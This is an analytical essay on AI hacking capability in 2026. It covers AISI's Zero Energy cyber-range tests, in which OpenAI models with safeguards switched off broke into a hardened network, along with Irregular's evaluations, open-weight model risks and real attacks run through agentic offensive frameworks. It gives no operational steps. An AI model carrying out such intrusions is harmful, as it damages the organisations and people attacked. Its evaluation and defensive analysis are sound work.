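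Two OpenAI models still got in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than two hours' pay for an expert on $100 an hour. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs are enough to show that this was not a fluke, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

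Only eight months earlier, AISI had reported the first success on a much easier network, which was small, weakly defended and took 32 steps to attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22, against 16 for the next best model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The software lacked recent updates and one standard protection, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders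 or responding to them.

The lack of defenders may matter most. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would have about a 1% chance of finishing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance would be about 20%, and at the speed of its fastest run, about 57%. Such a team would therefore have stopped most of these attacks, but it would stop far fewer as attacks get faster.

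Other limits of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled attacker.

### How sudden the jump was

Going from no successes to nothing but successes between one model and the next looks like a phase change. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and found a less abrupt improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tests on real software and hardware:

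| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of finished runs |
| Irregular: easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular: medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular: hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular: elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular: multi-step scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Still, most of the scores at least doubled, and neither model solved the most difficult challenges.

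A steady improvement can produce both patterns, because breaking into a network takes a chain of steps. If an attack has 32 steps, like the one in AISI's easier test, and a single failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the attack 73% of the time, and at 99.9%, 97% of the time. Real agents can retry a step, which makes the numbers less extreme. The jump on Zero Energy is therefore partly a result of all-or-nothing scoring. But real intrusions are also chains of steps, so a victim may experience gradual progress in AI as a sudden change.

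The underlying progress has also sped up. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing just under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have beaten the earlier projections.

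OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of that ability, but it is only one simulated network, so it provides limited support for claims about real ones.

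### Ability that anyone can download

Most criminals can't use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but they can use open-weight models. How many people get these abilities depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the danger of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyber attacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since 4 November.

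This fits AISI's view, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can't remove most of the ability without making the model worse at ordinary work. Moonshot's effort was still worthwhile because it doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, which could make a considerable difference over a long chain of steps.

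Scoring high on a hacking test is much easier than breaking into Zero Energy, and AISI has published results on that network only for OpenAI's models. In AISI's tests during 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models, and AISI later found a narrower gap. If open-weight models matched GPT-6.2 Astra six to ten months after its November 2026 tests, everyone would have access to a comparable model between May and September 2027. But AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

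### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI could do a great deal in tests before officials saw much effect on real attacks. On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin reported that experts had still not seen one. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise and dated it back to September. Official reports can evidently lag behind events by weeks or months, so a month with no reported rise is weak evidence that little is happening.

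Many of the new attacks involve what officials call agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which an AI model carries out several stages of an intrusion. Security professionals originally built them to test their clients' defences. Martin says attackers reportedly used one against the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has seen both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC blames the rise largely on the wide availability of such programs, cheap open models and the illegal resale of access to commercial models.

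The American cyber security agency has responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reported. On 5 December, FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described a broad shift towards "largely automated" attacks and dated the campaigns to at least October. (The title uses the American government's new official term for AI, and does not mean that the attackers have anything beyond current models.)

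These warnings contain few numbers. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached. Japan has published more useful figures. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

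Chance can't explain a rise that large if the breaches were independent, but they may not have been. If an intruder breaks into one company that stores data for 300 others, the regulator may receive 300 reports about one attack. Organisations also look harder for intruders after a public warning, and may find some who arrived months earlier. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to have involved AI, but this has not been confirmed. The figures are strong evidence that something got much worse, but poor evidence of how much of the change AI caused.

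AI's role in disruptions is easy to overstate. Officials attributed most of the technical failures that disrupted American services in the autumn to ordinary faults (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, said that no cyber attack had been tied to an order that grounded aircraft. He suggested that alarm about AI might have distracted people from preparing for other kinds of failure (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

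### The mass attack that did not arrive

An outbreak gives no gradual warning when it exploits a serious flaw in software that almost everyone uses. The world came close to this in October 2026. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

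Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

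This is evidence that AI has not changed cyber attack in kind. People trying to protect PHP found the flaws first, and developers, website owners and the press all reacted within days. However, five days is a short time, and a thief who had copied a database would have had no reason to announce it. Some organisations also protected themselves by taking their sites offline, which works for a few days but would do serious harm if flaws like these turned up every month.

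### When more of the same becomes something else

The NCSC and CISA both describe familiar attacks. CISA says the frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change the techniques they use or the flaws they look for. According to the NCSC, the tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, and good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be quieter. On this evidence, established defences work as well as they did before, but many organisations have never fully put them in place.

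The other side can accept all of those facts. Suppose a company's network has 1,000 possible entry points and one is unsecured. A human attacker with time to try 20 of them has a 2% chance of getting in. A program that tries all 1,000 will find the unsecured one. Neither the company's security nor the method of attack has changed, but a company that was fairly safe is now almost certain to be breached. It had been relying, without knowing it, on attackers getting tired before they found the way in.

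Small organisations have lost a similar protection. An attack is profitable only if the chance of success multiplied by the likely gain exceeds the cost. If a team of criminals spends $20,000 on an attempt that works half the time, it needs a victim worth more than $40,000. At $168 an attempt, with the same odds, a victim worth $340 would be enough. A dental practice that was once not worth attacking becomes a reasonable target, along with thousands of others. Criminals still have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, so the real cost won't fall that far, but even a much smaller fall would make many more targets worthwhile.

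For a defender who does everything right, the effect of more attacks depends on what it means to stop "nearly all" of them. If good practice stopped a random 99% of attempts, ten attempts a year would carry about a 10% chance of a breach, and a thousand would make at least one almost certain. But if it blocks whole types of attack, the thousandth attempt of that type fails for the same reason as the first. The NCSC's finding that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses supports this more hopeful reading. More attacks alone should not defeat a company that has applied good practice everywhere, although hardly any large organisation can be sure that it has.

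Speed is a better candidate for a change in kind. The test is how much time defenders have, and the fastest attacks no longer leave enough for safeguards that depend on a person's decision. The FBI now recommends that organisations set up their systems to cut off stolen accounts and isolate infected machines automatically, and have people review the decisions afterwards. This gives defenders a replacement safeguard, though systems that act before a person reviews the decision will sometimes make mistakes.

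Identifying attackers may also get harder. Investigators often recognise a group by its tools and habits, but those clues are less useful if criminals and intelligence services all use the same program. The FBI named no culprits in its December warning. But even before AI, fear of punishment did little to restrain most hackers who work from abroad.

There is much less evidence that AI has changed how much damage one attack can do. NotPetya spread around the world in 2017 without modern AI, and none of these 2026 reports describes a single attack on that scale. The incidents CISA reports at critical infrastructure organisations may not have cut anyone's power or water, since the intruders may have reached only office computers. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. An attack that shut down hospitals or water supplies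 for weeks would come much closer to the mass harm that this debate is mainly about.

The speed and volume of attacks have therefore changed the threat in kind for some victims, mainly organisations that were safe because they were obscure or because attackers lacked patience. The threat has not yet changed in kind overall, because careful organisations can still protect themselves in familiar ways and each attack still does limited harm.

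### How long good practice will be enough

The NCSC's reassurance applies to the attacks it has seen, which mostly used cheap models and known weaknesses. In the Zero Energy test, by contrast, two models broke in without help, even though its builders had followed much of the NCSC's advice. The agency had reason to call this a step change. Good practice is enough against today's typical attacker but may not stop one using the best current model.

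An NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 had already predicted that AI tools would very probably give intrusion capability to more states and non-state groups. If open-weight models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, attackers who now look for unprotected systems could begin to break into protected ones. Defenders would have the same models by then and might use them to find and repair weaknesses first, as happens in analyses where the attackers' advantage is temporary. A large bank could probably make those repairs in time, but a small hospital might depend on its suppliers to make them.

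AISI could reduce the uncertainty by rerunning Zero Energy with current software, the setup error corrected and a security team on duty. If the models still succeeded in most runs, it would be hard to argue that ordinary good practice is enough. If they failed, that would suggest that alert staff or working automated systems can still stop them. Repeating the test with each new open-weight model would show how soon ordinary criminals might have the same ability.

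Investigators could also record what share of victims had followed official advice before the attack. The NCSC says that almost none of the successful attacks it has seen would have worked against an organisation that had followed this advice. If that share rose to a third or a half while the advice stayed up to date, the old safeguards would be failing, even if attackers still used only methods that security professionals recognised.
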